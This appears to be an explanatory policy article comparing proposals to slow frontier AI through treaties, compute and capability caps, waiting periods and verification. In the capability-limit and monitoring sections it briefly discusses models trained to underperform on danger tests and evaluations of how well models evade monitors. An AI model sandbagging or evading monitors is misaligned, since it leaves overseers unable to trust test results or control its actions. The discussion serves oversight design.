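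The limits could end once researchers had spent years successfully solving alignment problems, experts agreed on methods that work for superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse were in place. Scher and colleagues leave the exact conditions open.

### A pause only when evaluators find a danger

A less drastic treaty would let frontier development continue until audits found an unacceptable risk. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and recommends a "conditional AI safety treaty" of this kind. Developers would have to submit to audits if they used more than a set amount of training compute. Government AI safety institutes, which several countries have set up to test advanced models, would examine each model during training, with access to its inner workings. If they found such a risk, member states would have to make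 sure that the developer paused.

The institutes would also choose the threshold. Earlier proposals offer little guidance because they differ by a factor of 10,000. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed 10²¹ operations, with a review by member states at least once a year. PauseAI, a campaign group, proposed 10²⁵.

The conditional treaty would burden a careful developer much less than a general halt, because it would require a pause only for dangerous models. However, Scholefield and colleagues don't say what should happen if the institutes cannot tell whether a model poses an unacceptable risk. They write that the institutes should be convinced that it does not, but the duty to pause arises when the institutes determine that it does. Such uncertainty could be the usual case, since Britain's institute has said that its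 tests cannot currently certify a system as safe. A treaty would have to specify whether a developer may continue while the evaluators are in doubt.

Each state would enforce the treaty on its own territory. The treaty could work only if both the United States and China joined, but the recommendations do not set a minimum number of ratifications for it to enter into force.

### An agency modelled on the nuclear one

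The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is the most common model for a new AI body. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes how IAEA inspectors track all the nuclear material in a country using seals, cameras and visits, some at short notice.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) designed an International AI Agency along these lines. Governments would regulate training runs above about 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the limit in Scher and colleagues' treaty. The agency would harmonise their standards, check compliance and help spread the benefits of AI. It would promote frontier AI as well as make it safe, so it would not slow anyone down by itself. But once governments had an agency that knew about every large training run, they could limit the pace of development without building a new enforcement system.

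Belfield proposes punishing non-compliance by cutting off a country's supply of chips. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant. This rule is modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty's restrictions on exports of nuclear material. A country could not easily prepare for a cut-off by stockpiling, because chips soon become outdated. The agreement would need only a few active members, since the companies that matter to chip production are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

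These institutions would begin gradually. Governments would first test models and develop common standards, then monitor compliance remotely, and only later try out inspections of data centres. Belfield expects the agency to start with American allies and probably without China. Threatening to withhold chips would have little effect on China, because export controls already deny it the best ones. Offering to relax those controls in return for inspections might have more effect.

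Critics of the nuclear model say the IAEA depends too much on other bodies. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) explains that the IAEA can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, but countries with a veto there can protect themselves and their allies. States can also decline the most intrusive inspections. Inspectors can measure nuclear material, but AI capabilities have no comparable unit. Belfield replies that training a frontier model takes chips, buildings and electricity on a scale that inspectors can observe. This is a good answer for large training runs but a weaker one for research and for later improvements that need less computing power.

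| | Scher and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues | Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Monitoring from 10²² operations, a ban from 10²⁴ | For the national institutes to choose | About 10²⁶ operations |
| Above the threshold | No training, apart from approved exceptions | Audits, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable | Risk assessment, testing and eventually inspection |
| Who decides | A US–China council, with a veto each | National institutes | National regulators, with an international agency checking them |
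| Response to breach | Queries, then sanctions, and force as a last resort | Enforcement by each state | Loss of access to advanced chips |
| Resuming | After years of success in alignment research | Not specified, presumably when the institutes are satisfied | No general halt to lift |
| Start | Both the US and China needed; 120 days to gather the chips | Both the US and China needed; no ratification rule | In phases, probably among American allies |

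### What existing bodies can do

No existing body could run any of these arrangements. The United Nations can bring almost every government together, and its secretary-general, António Guterres, has supported an AI agency similar to the IAEA. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a proposal by Robinson for the UN to convene such an agency by 2028, with the United States and China starting negotiations at once. The Security Council can also impose sanctions, as it did on Iran over its nuclear programme. But the United States and China, the countries whose compliance matters most, both have a veto, so the council could not act against either of them.

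National AI institutes have technical skill but limited authority. The British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and a wider network of institutes lets governments compare methods. Developers have often cooperated voluntarily. An institute that found something alarming could warn its government, but it would need legal authority to stop a training run.

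The institutes also face a problem of trust. Scholefield and colleagues cite research suggesting that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country. China would then have to accept the American institute's findings on American models, and vice versa. China was also not in the original network of institutes, although it had taken part in the international AI summits. Those summits are useful for announcing agreements, but when Belfield was writing they had no permanent staff to check what happened afterwards.

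### How DuPont came to support a treaty

The American company DuPont set a precedent by resisting national limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) but accepting international ones. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners and foam packaging. The chemicals destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. By late 1986 DuPont made 20% to 25% of the world's supply, according to Rachel's Hazardous Waste News' *DuPont Now Favors Controls on Chemicals Harming Earth's Ozone* (1986).

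DuPont had resisted controls on CFCs for years. After Ronald Reagan became president in 1981, it suspended research into substitutes because it no longer expected political pressure, according to *Du Pont*, a critical history by Greenpeace. In 1986, however, it supported limits on production worldwide. Its position statement said that resolving the scientific uncertainties could take decades, so it would be prudent to limit emissions in the meantime. The company added that "only cooperative action among countries will be effective", partly because controls raised questions of trade and economic fairness. The following year it told Congress that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation". Much like today's AI developers, DuPont would accept limits on everyone but was reluctant to accept them alone.

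*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) attributes the change largely to self-interest. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and DuPont and a few other producers had promising alternatives that could earn more. An international limit would create a market for these alternatives. The discovery of a hole in the ozone layer and the threat of regulation at home added political pressure. DuPont could expect some limit anyway, and an international one would also apply to its foreign competitors.

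In September 1987, representatives of 46 nations adopted the Montreal Protocol. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*, it required a freeze on production at 1986 levels from July 1990, a 20% cut in consumption by June 1994 and a further 30% by June 1999. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs and related goods with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join. Developing countries received special terms.

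The first version of the Montreal Protocol was weak. DuPont continued to campaign against effective controls after the signing, according to Greenpeace, and its chairman was still writing to senators about them on 4 March 1988. That month, the company announced that it would phase out CFCs, after what INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026) describes as nearly two decades of wavering. By then, new data had strengthened the evidence that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer.

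The treaty's drafters had prepared for such news by providing for regular reviews of the limits based on scientific, technical and economic information, as Talbot explains in *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol*. Governments tightened the controls in 1990. Falkner (2005) argues that the later revisions turned a partial solution into an effective one, and that companies using CFCs played an important part alongside those making them. Food-packaging companies, for example, agreed to switch to slightly more expensive substitutes, with no noticeable price increase for customers. The protocol has since halted 99% of global production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018) in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*.

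### Which of these advantages AI shares

Like CFCs, frontier AI has few producers. The chip industry is even more concentrated, and Belfield points out that many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies. By comparison, nuclear goods under export control have six to 59 manufacturers each.

A framework could also use trade measures. Belfield proposes withholding chips from countries that do not comply. Trager and colleagues, as summarised by Scholefield and colleagues, propose that countries meeting international standards restrict trade in AI products with those that don't. Some evidence beyond the Montreal Protocol supports this approach. Research that both papers draw on finds that treaties have worked better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement.

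The main thing AI lacks is a substitute product. DuPont could replace one product with another, but an AI developer that slows down has nothing to sell in place of its next model. It could still sell its existing models, and even Scher and colleagues would permit specialised AI for uses such as medical diagnosis. These would reduce the loss but wouldn't give developers a reason to want the treaty.

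Safety could play a similar role for some companies, since a developer with better safeguards than its rivals would gain from a law that required them. Critics such as Sacks see this as evidence that Anthropic's proposals are self-serving. They may be, but DuPont also expected to profit from the Montreal Protocol, and the treaty still worked. A company's interest in a rule is a good reason to examine the rule closely, but a poor reason on its own to reject it.

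Governments also agree less about the danger of AI than they came to agree about the ozone hole, which scientists could measure. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a similar contrast between the unified response to the bombing of Hiroshima and the lack of international consensus on the risks of AI. The Hugging Face breach worried many people, but it did not settle how dangerous future models will be.

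The most important difference between an AI pause and the Montreal Protocol is what a cheater could gain. A country that secretly made CFCs could earn some money, but the damage to the ozone layer built up over years, so other countries had time to find out and respond. A developer that secretly continued training while its rivals paused might gain a lead they could not close. Negotiators could copy the protocol's modest beginning and regular reviews, but they would need much faster checks and responses.

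### Is such a framework realistic?

According to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026), Amodei still thought in January 2026 that slowing AI was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. Goldstein thinks Anthropic has understated the obstacles. He argues that a global pause cannot be achieved without Beijing, and that nobody could enforce one without controlling the supply of chips. Scher and colleagues also concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist. These doubts about a full pause in 2026 are hard to dispute.

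One reply is that the lower levels of agreement need less trust. In September, the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded. Neither country has to slow down or believe the other's promises to benefit from a warning. Scher and colleagues would also start with transparency and confidence-building measures and work up to their full treaty.

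But the lower levels would hardly slow AI development. Developers could respect a ban on AI-designed weapons and test every model before release while improving their models as fast as ever. These agreements are useful mainly as practice for a slowdown. Officials would learn whom to call, testers would develop methods that both sides accept, and each government would see whether the other kept small promises.

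There may not be enough time for practice. Belfield counts 13 years between the IAEA's founding and its model agreement on inspections. Lifland thinks the American lead over China is far too short for the slowdown that safety requires. He would have the United States pause AI research first, as soon as possible, to show China that it was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

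Under Lifland's plan, the United States would give up part of its lead before China had promised anything, which is a lot to ask of a government that fears falling behind. A less demanding way to save time would be to prepare for the harder agreements while negotiating the easier ones. For example, the United States and China could each let foreign inspectors practise at one data centre now, before either had accepted any limit on what it trains there.

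## What exactly would be limited, and how would it be measured?

Foreign inspectors would need to know what to measure before they could practise at a data centre. An agreement could cap training compute, a model's measured capability, the use of AI in AI research, or how soon one model may help build the next. Developers would have some way to comply with any of these limits and still keep much of their speed.

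| What the agreement caps | Unit | Who could measure it | How a developer could obey and stay fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations per model | The developer, with an auditor or cloud provider as a check | Find more efficient algorithms |
| Measured capability | A test score, or the error in predicting text | Outside testers with access to unreleased models | Improve what the test leaves out, or make the model score badly |
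| AI in AI research | A share of the work, or the resulting speed-up | Evaluators inside the company | Leave routine tasks to people and the important ones to AI |
| Time between models | Days | An auditor who knows when each model was ready | Carry on with the previous model |

### Training compute

The number of operations in a training run is the number of chips, times the operations each can perform per second, times the fraction of that speed they reach in practice, times the length of the run in seconds. For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40% of that speed, perform 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. The developer has all these figures, and an outsider who knows roughly how many chips the developer has can check whether its total is plausible. Compute limits appeal to people who draft treaties largely because the total is this simple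 to calculate and check.

But a fixed cap weakens as algorithms improve, and they may be improving faster than the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues assumed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If a treaty caps training at C operations and efficiency grows g-fold per year, then after t years a run at the cap can achieve what would have taken C × gᵗ operations at the start. With a cap of 10²⁶ and sixfold growth, developers could after two years train a model that would have taken 3.6 × 10²⁷ operations when the cap was set. To hold capability constant, the treaty would have to lower the cap to 2.8 × 10²⁴ over those two years, halving it about every four and a half months.

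Efficiency gains also let more people reach a given level. At full speed, about 3,200 of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in a year, and they would cost about $100 million at 2025 prices. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, after two years about 90 chips costing less than $3 million could do equivalent work. Inspectors would then have to search for much smaller clusters.

A cap of 10²⁶ operations would already miss much of the frontier. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) says that algorithmic progress has dominated recent capability gains. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and outsiders had typically overestimated the figure. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, added in a post covered by 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*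 (2026) that many used far fewer. The international agency Belfield proposes, whose members would regulate runs above about 10²⁶ operations, would therefore not have covered most of these models.

In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute. Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded 10²⁶, which is possible because Kaplan wrote only about "most" models. The disclosure is a strong argument against a fixed cap at that level, but a weaker one against the cap of 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues propose, which they would combine with restrictions on research.

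### Computing power for research

Developers find better algorithms largely by running experiments, which require chips. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though algorithms have driven most of the recent gains. An agreement could therefore cap the total computing power a company uses to make models more capable, regardless of the size of its largest training run.

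*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company might limit the share of its compute used for capabilities research. The company would log the GPU-hours of every job on its chips, convert them to hours on a common type of chip, and sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. Work that helped both safety and capabilities would count as capabilities research. The company might publish the totals every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not counted as capabilities research, and an outside auditor would check them. In the paper's example, pacing cuts capabilities research from about two-thirds of the company's compute to 20%, and more than half goes to serving customers.

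A company could cheat by labelling capabilities research as safety work or by running experiments on someone else's chips. Dean and Larsen think their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. A cap on the share of compute used for research also restricts research less as a company buys more chips. A developer at the 20% limit would have as much compute for research as it had before the cap if its total compute grew 3.3-fold. A limit on the absolute number of GPU-hours would prevent this.

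California legislators are considering a cap of this kind. SB 27, a bill introduced on 8 December, would limit the share of compute that very large developers may spend on frontier research and would impose a waiting period on new models, both from April 2027. The bill does not yet specify the percentage or the number of days. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, but they found several ways around it:

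- Models trained with 10²⁵ operations or fewer are exempt. Lifland and colleagues think that a fresh model below this line can probably already beat the older, larger models that a wait of several months would leave available.
- Each developer may choose how to count its operations, so it can pick the method that makes its research share look smallest.
- A start-up could do research with a large developer's newest model, and the results could find their way back to that developer.

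The exemption would matter more each year. At sixfold yearly efficiency gains, work that now takes 10²⁶ operations would fall below the 10²⁵ threshold after about 15 months.

### Measured capability

A limit on capability would remain effective as algorithms improved, provided that someone could measure capability reliably. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as the measure, which OpenAI also uses in its plan to limit superintelligence. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Testers give it text that was not in its training data, take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to each piece that actually came next, and average the results. This average is called the loss, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain as if it were choosing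 among eight equally likely options, so a lower perplexity means better predictions.

Pachocki wants labs to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each lab would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Sam Altman called Pachocki's post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own curve, but raised three objections. The first is that loss measures only pretraining, so it misses what a model learns from reinforcement learning. In his figures, reported in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's internal capability index and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a loss limit would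 have stopped GPT-4.5 first and let the more capable o3 through.

His second objection is that a developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong, and would lose almost nothing by doing so. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks used to train models, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that companies could also use the time to look for better training methods.

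OpenAI's record supports the first objection. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the company's loss hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, except in the larger GPT-4.5. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's level in 2023 would have permitted nearly all the progress OpenAI made until late 2025. He adds that companies divide text into pieces differently and train on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Independent testers could partly solve this by measuring every model's loss per character on the same secret text.

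Loss is still a useful warning sign because it falls when a better algorithm improves pretraining, even if the number of operations does not rise. It has been falling quickly at OpenAI since GPT-5.3. Tracking it as one measure among several would have revealed the recent acceleration in pretraining, which a count of operations could have missed.

Test scores can reflect the whole of training. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index, using a statistical method from school examinations that estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability at the same time. On this index, the best models improved almost twice as fast in the last two years it covered as in the two years before. Anthropic's version adds its own private tests, and its scores cannot be compared with the public ones. An agreement would need everyone to use the same version,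 with questions that developers had not seen.

The testers would also have to keep replacing their questions. Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a general-knowledge test on which GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020. By 2025 models scored about 90%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and a limit set at 95% would never have taken effect.

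Other tests look for a specific danger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test for a biological weapons threshold in which novices attempt a simulated series of steps with and without the model, and testers measure how much the model helps. This is closer to what governments worry about than a general score. But developers could train a model to do badly on the test, or stop just short of the threshold and run many copies of it together.

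Lifland thinks capping research compute is more promising than blocking models at capability thresholds. He would still give governments the power to block models, but expects those decisions to be disputed judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is immature. This seems right for an agreement between rivals, who will accept a count of chip-hours more easily than a judgement that a model is too capable. Capability tests are better suited to deciding when stricter rules should begin.

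### AI's share of AI research

If the danger is that AI systems will take over their own development, the most direct limit would be on how much of that work they do. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to report how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates compute.

The first of these would be hard to turn into a cap. Claude already wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's new code in May, when people were still better at choosing experiments. Under a cap on AI-written code, a developer could assign routine programming to its staff and let AI systems choose the experiments, which would speed up research more than AI-written code would.

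Surveys of staff are no better. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that a survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people struggle to judge such things accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

METR then tried to measure how much faster Anthropic's models were improving as a result. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes the method and findings. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, from August to October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on headcount, training compute, AI use and the scores of models Anthropic had not released. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave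 it free use of its models.

The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the capability index. Since October 2025 its scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR estimated that the pace had roughly doubled, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

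METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. It saw no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year. Lorica (2026) cautions in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that most of the evidence concerned tasks with clear answers, so messier real-world work may not have sped up as much.

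The public could not check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the redactions included an analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's conclusions depended on that material. Anthropic's reason is sensible, because publishing the methods behind an acceleration could spread it. But under an agreement, OpenAI or a Chinese developer would have to accept an evaluator's conclusion without seeing the redacted evidence.

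The unreleased models also mattered to the result. Mowshowitz observes that with public models alone, one could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from a jump at Mythos. Testers who saw only public models would learn of an acceleration late.

A dispute about Anthropic's policy shows how hard it would be to enforce a limit on acceleration. In August the company said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a fuller, private version put the speed-up at slightly less than twofold but called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but said that they might already have crossed the company's early-warning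 threshold.

Nobody can enforce a limit of 2 with a measurement that ranges from 1.5 to 2.8, unless the rule specifies what happens when the range includes the limit. The rule could, for example, take effect once the middle estimate passed 1.5, which would cause some false alarms but fewer misses. Measurement may also be too slow. An eleven-week evaluation takes up almost two-thirds of a 120-day model cycle, so a new model could be nearly ready before evaluators had finished with the last one. Permanent embedded evaluators could work faster because they would not have to start from scratch each time.

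### Amodei's five principles and the waiting period

Amodei's five-part outline for a law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. According to Parekh's summary, it includes risk assessments, outside tests, embedded evaluators, a speed limit, and capability thresholds that would block models whose safety and security had not improved to match their capabilities. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and the government could block training, internal use or release.

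The assessments, tests and evaluators would slow a developer only if they found a problem or if the work itself took time. The speed limit would make every company with a significantly better model wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one, even if that model was safe. Anthropic's 14-day trial is a shorter version of this rule.

A waiting period is measured in days, a unit everyone agrees on, but it is harder to decide when the count starts. A developer saves many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and could claim that the wait began with an early one. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes requiring the developer to file a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact model, with an auditor. The developer could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until the wait was over. Further training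 would change the fingerprint, so the developer would have to file again.

Suppose a developer needs 120 days to produce each model. If all work on the next one stopped during the wait, a 60-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 180 days and a 90-day wait to 210, an increase of 50% or 75%. These are upper limits, because the developer could still do research with its previous model. If the new model makes research s times as fast as the old one does, a day of research with the old model achieves 1/s as much as a day with the new one. A wait of W days then delays the next model by W × (1 − 1/s) days.

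| Speed of research with the new model, compared with the old | 120-day cycle with a 60-day wait | 120-day cycle with a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 132 days (10% longer) | 138 days (15% longer) |
| 2 times | 150 days (25% longer) | 165 days (38% longer) |
| No progress possible with the old model | 180 days (50% longer) | 210 days (75% longer) |

The wait therefore slows progress only a little when each model is slightly better than the last, and much more when each model greatly speeds up research. That is a good property in a rule against runaway self-improvement. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which restrains the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

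But developers could reduce the effect of the wait by making smaller improvements more often. If a company filed a new checkpoint every week, one would become available every week after the first 60 days. Its researchers would always be working with tools at least 60 days old, but those tools would keep improving. A company might also argue that none of these small steps was a "significantly" more capable model. annawang closes this gap by comparing each checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait, so that small gains add up.

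*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested the rule in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, because research continued with an AI model that was only slightly behind. Amodei had hoped that pacing would gain "an extra year or two", but by this estimate his opening proposal would gain about a third of a year. Such forecasts are very uncertain, but the reason for the small delay is sound and does not depend on the exact numbers. To gain a year, legislators would need to make the wait much longer or combine it with a cap on research compute.

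Those two limits make up for each other's weaknesses fairly well. The compute cap slows research immediately, including research by people, while the wait matters most once AI systems do nearly all the research. An agreement that used both would still need capability tests to decide which models had to wait.

### What evidence should end a slowdown?

A waiting period ends on a fixed date whatever testers have found, whereas the limit in Pachocki's scheme would stay until monitoring had improved enough. Developers would probably prefer a fixed date because they can plan around it, but it gives them no reason to finish the safety work early and doesn't require them to continue if they need longer. annawang suggests that the test period may have to get longer as models grow, because some problems appear only over long tasks or when many agents work together.

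Monitoring is the most promising basis for a test. Kaplan wants companies to track how well models evade monitoring, how capable they are overall, and how much they speed up AI research. Evaluators could instruct a model to attempt forbidden actions during ordinary work and count how many the company's monitors caught. If the monitors caught all of 300 independent attempts, evaluators could be 95% confident that the monitors miss fewer than 1% of attempts of that kind. Evaluators should also try to understand why a model acts as it does, because it might misbehave in ways they had not thought of. Still, this test has a clear pass mark, which a promise to wait until a model is safe lacks.

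A period without serious incidents is much weaker evidence. If a developer averages three a year, occurring at random, it has about a 61% chance of going any 60 days without one. A slowdown may also reduce incidents by reducing risky work, so incidents could return when the developer speeds up again.

Someone other than the developer should judge the developer's evidence. METR agreed with Anthropic's February report that the risk from automated research was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere. It found that Anthropic's own evidence did not adequately support the claim. A company in a hurry to resume could make a similarly unsupported case for a conclusion that is wrong.

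An agreement could therefore set the tests and pass marks before the slowdown began and have outside evaluators decide whether they were met. It could also raise the limits in stages, for instance by letting capabilities research rise from 20% of compute to 30%, then repeating the monitoring tests before raising it further. If the monitors began to miss things at 30%, the developers would return to 20%, which is easier to accept than stopping altogether.

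## Could each party check that the others had slowed?

Pass marks are useful only if each party believes the results the others report. In June, Anthropic said that developers must be able to confirm that others have stopped or slowed, and that nobody must be able to use the slowdown to get ahead in secret. Inspectors can confirm that a rival has slowed by checking the work it declares, but to rule out secret progress they must also search for undeclared work.

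*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides the problem in the same way. For declared work, inspectors must confirm that a developer trained its models as it says and that its test results are genuine. For undeclared work, they must account for all the computing power in known data centres, then make sure that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips. The paper considers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so that inspectors can leave smaller users alone.

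### Why AI is harder to inspect than missiles

Anthropic cites as a precedent the 1987 treaty that abolished American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. Each country stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants, where they could check anything leaving that was big enough to hold a missile. Inspectors also watched workers destroy the missiles, which could not be restored afterward.

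An AI model is a file, and a two-terabyte file takes less than half an hour to copy at ten gigabits per second. A developer cannot prove that it has deleted every copy, so inspectors have a better chance of monitoring the chips used to train the model.

Companies use the same chips to train models and to answer customers' questions, so a busy data centre is not evidence of cheating. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy 100,000 fast chips for about 29 days. A company with a million chips could use a tenth of them for such a run while the rest served customers. Research can be even harder to detect, because a better algorithm may start as an idea and a few small experiments.

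Slowing is also harder to verify than stopping. Any large training run would breach a halt on all frontier training, but if developers may continue at a reduced pace, inspectors have to measure how much work each developer does and decide what kind of work it is.

Inspection can also give away secrets. An inspector could count missiles without learning how to build a better one, but one who reads a developer's training code may learn what makes it faster. Baker and colleagues therefore focus on checks that could confirm compliance without exposing models, data or code to theft.

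| Method | What it can reveal | What it misses | How intrusive it is | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories and supply records | Who has how many chips | What the chips are doing | Low | Could start now for new chips |
| Power data and satellite images | Large data centres, often during construction | Small sites, and the kind of work inside | Low | Ready, but only as a supplement |
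| Intelligence gathering | Hidden sites and projects | Unpredictable | High, and without consent | In use |
| Data-centre inspection | The number and type of chips, and how they are connected | What they compute, unless inspectors also see records | High | Possible now if the host agrees |
| Security features inside chips | The programs and data a chip uses | Work on older, insecure chips | High | Needs research and perhaps new chips |
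| Devices attached to chips | Data traffic or power use | Work too small to stand out from measurement error | High | Needs research, but could fit existing chips |
| Declarations checked by sampling | Whether declared jobs match their descriptions | Jobs missing from the declaration | Medium to high | Simple versions could start now |
| Interviews and whistleblowing | Secret projects and false labels | Projects with few or very loyal staff | Medium | Nearly ready |
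| Embedded evaluators | How a company does its research and safety work | Work outside the systems they can see | Very high | Started at Anthropic |

### Looking for the chips

Only a few companies make advanced AI chips. They could record each chip's serial number and buyer, and inspectors could compare these records with the chips they find in data centres. The number of chips sold, minus those scrapped, should equal the number on site.

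The records would have to be very accurate. Suppose suppliers had sold ten million chips and inspectors could find 99% of them. The missing 100,000 would be enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in a month. Most of them might be broken or wrongly recorded, but inspectors would not know that. A registry would work best for new chips, which inspectors could track from the factory. For chips already sold, Scher and colleagues' draft treaty gives members 120 days to move all but the smallest groups of them into monitored sites.

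A very large data centre is hard to conceal. An Nvidia H100 chip uses up to 700 watts, and cooling and other equipment roughly double that. A site with 100,000 of them needs about 140 megawatts, roughly the average consumption of 100,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph the building, the cooling equipment and the power lines, often months before the chips are running. But about 8,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in a year at 40% of full speed, and a site that size needs only about 11 megawatts, which many factories use. Images and electricity data also don't show whether a site is training a model or serving one. Baker and colleagues count satellite images among the less robust checks that could supplement the main ones.

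Intelligence agencies can look for hidden sites through informants, intercepted communications and hacking. They may be able to do this without the other side's cooperation, and so before any agreement exists. But outsiders have trouble verifying what an agency finds. A government that reveals its evidence may expose the source, and if it withholds the evidence, the accused country can deny the charge.

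### Finding out what the chips are doing

Scher and Thiergart (2024) concluded in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many of the ideal technical checks were not yet feasible, but that more access, such as physical inspection of data centres, could often replace them. Verification is therefore partly a political choice, because a government that wants an agreement soon can admit inspectors instead of waiting for better devices.

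Inspectors would catch a breach sooner if they visited more often. If they arrive at random, once every 30 days on average, they have a 62% chance of visiting during a 29-day training run. With one visit a week on average, the chance is 98%. A visit would catch the run only if inspectors recognised it, so they would need access to the site's computer records or a device that reports what the chips are doing.

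Baker and colleagues examine three technologies for checking this. One uses security features inside the chip. Some chips can already block unapproved software from starting or protect data while they process it. Engineers could extend these features so that the chip also records its work for confidential analysis. This could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but it poses severe security problems, because a country might have to rely on chips from a supplier it doesn't trust. Owners might also have to replace insecure chips.

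Another device, a network tap, copies the data that chips exchange. Thousands of chips have to communicate constantly during a large training run, and a trusted computer could compare that traffic with the job the developer declared. Both sides would examine the tap before anyone installed it.

Analog sensors measure physical quantities, such as power use. Analysts would use the measurements to estimate how much computing a site had done, then compare the estimate with the total of its declared jobs. They would also repeat parts of those jobs on a small, secure group of chips to see whether the results matched. At a site with a million chips, a 5% error in the estimate could hide the work of 50,000 chips, which could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days.

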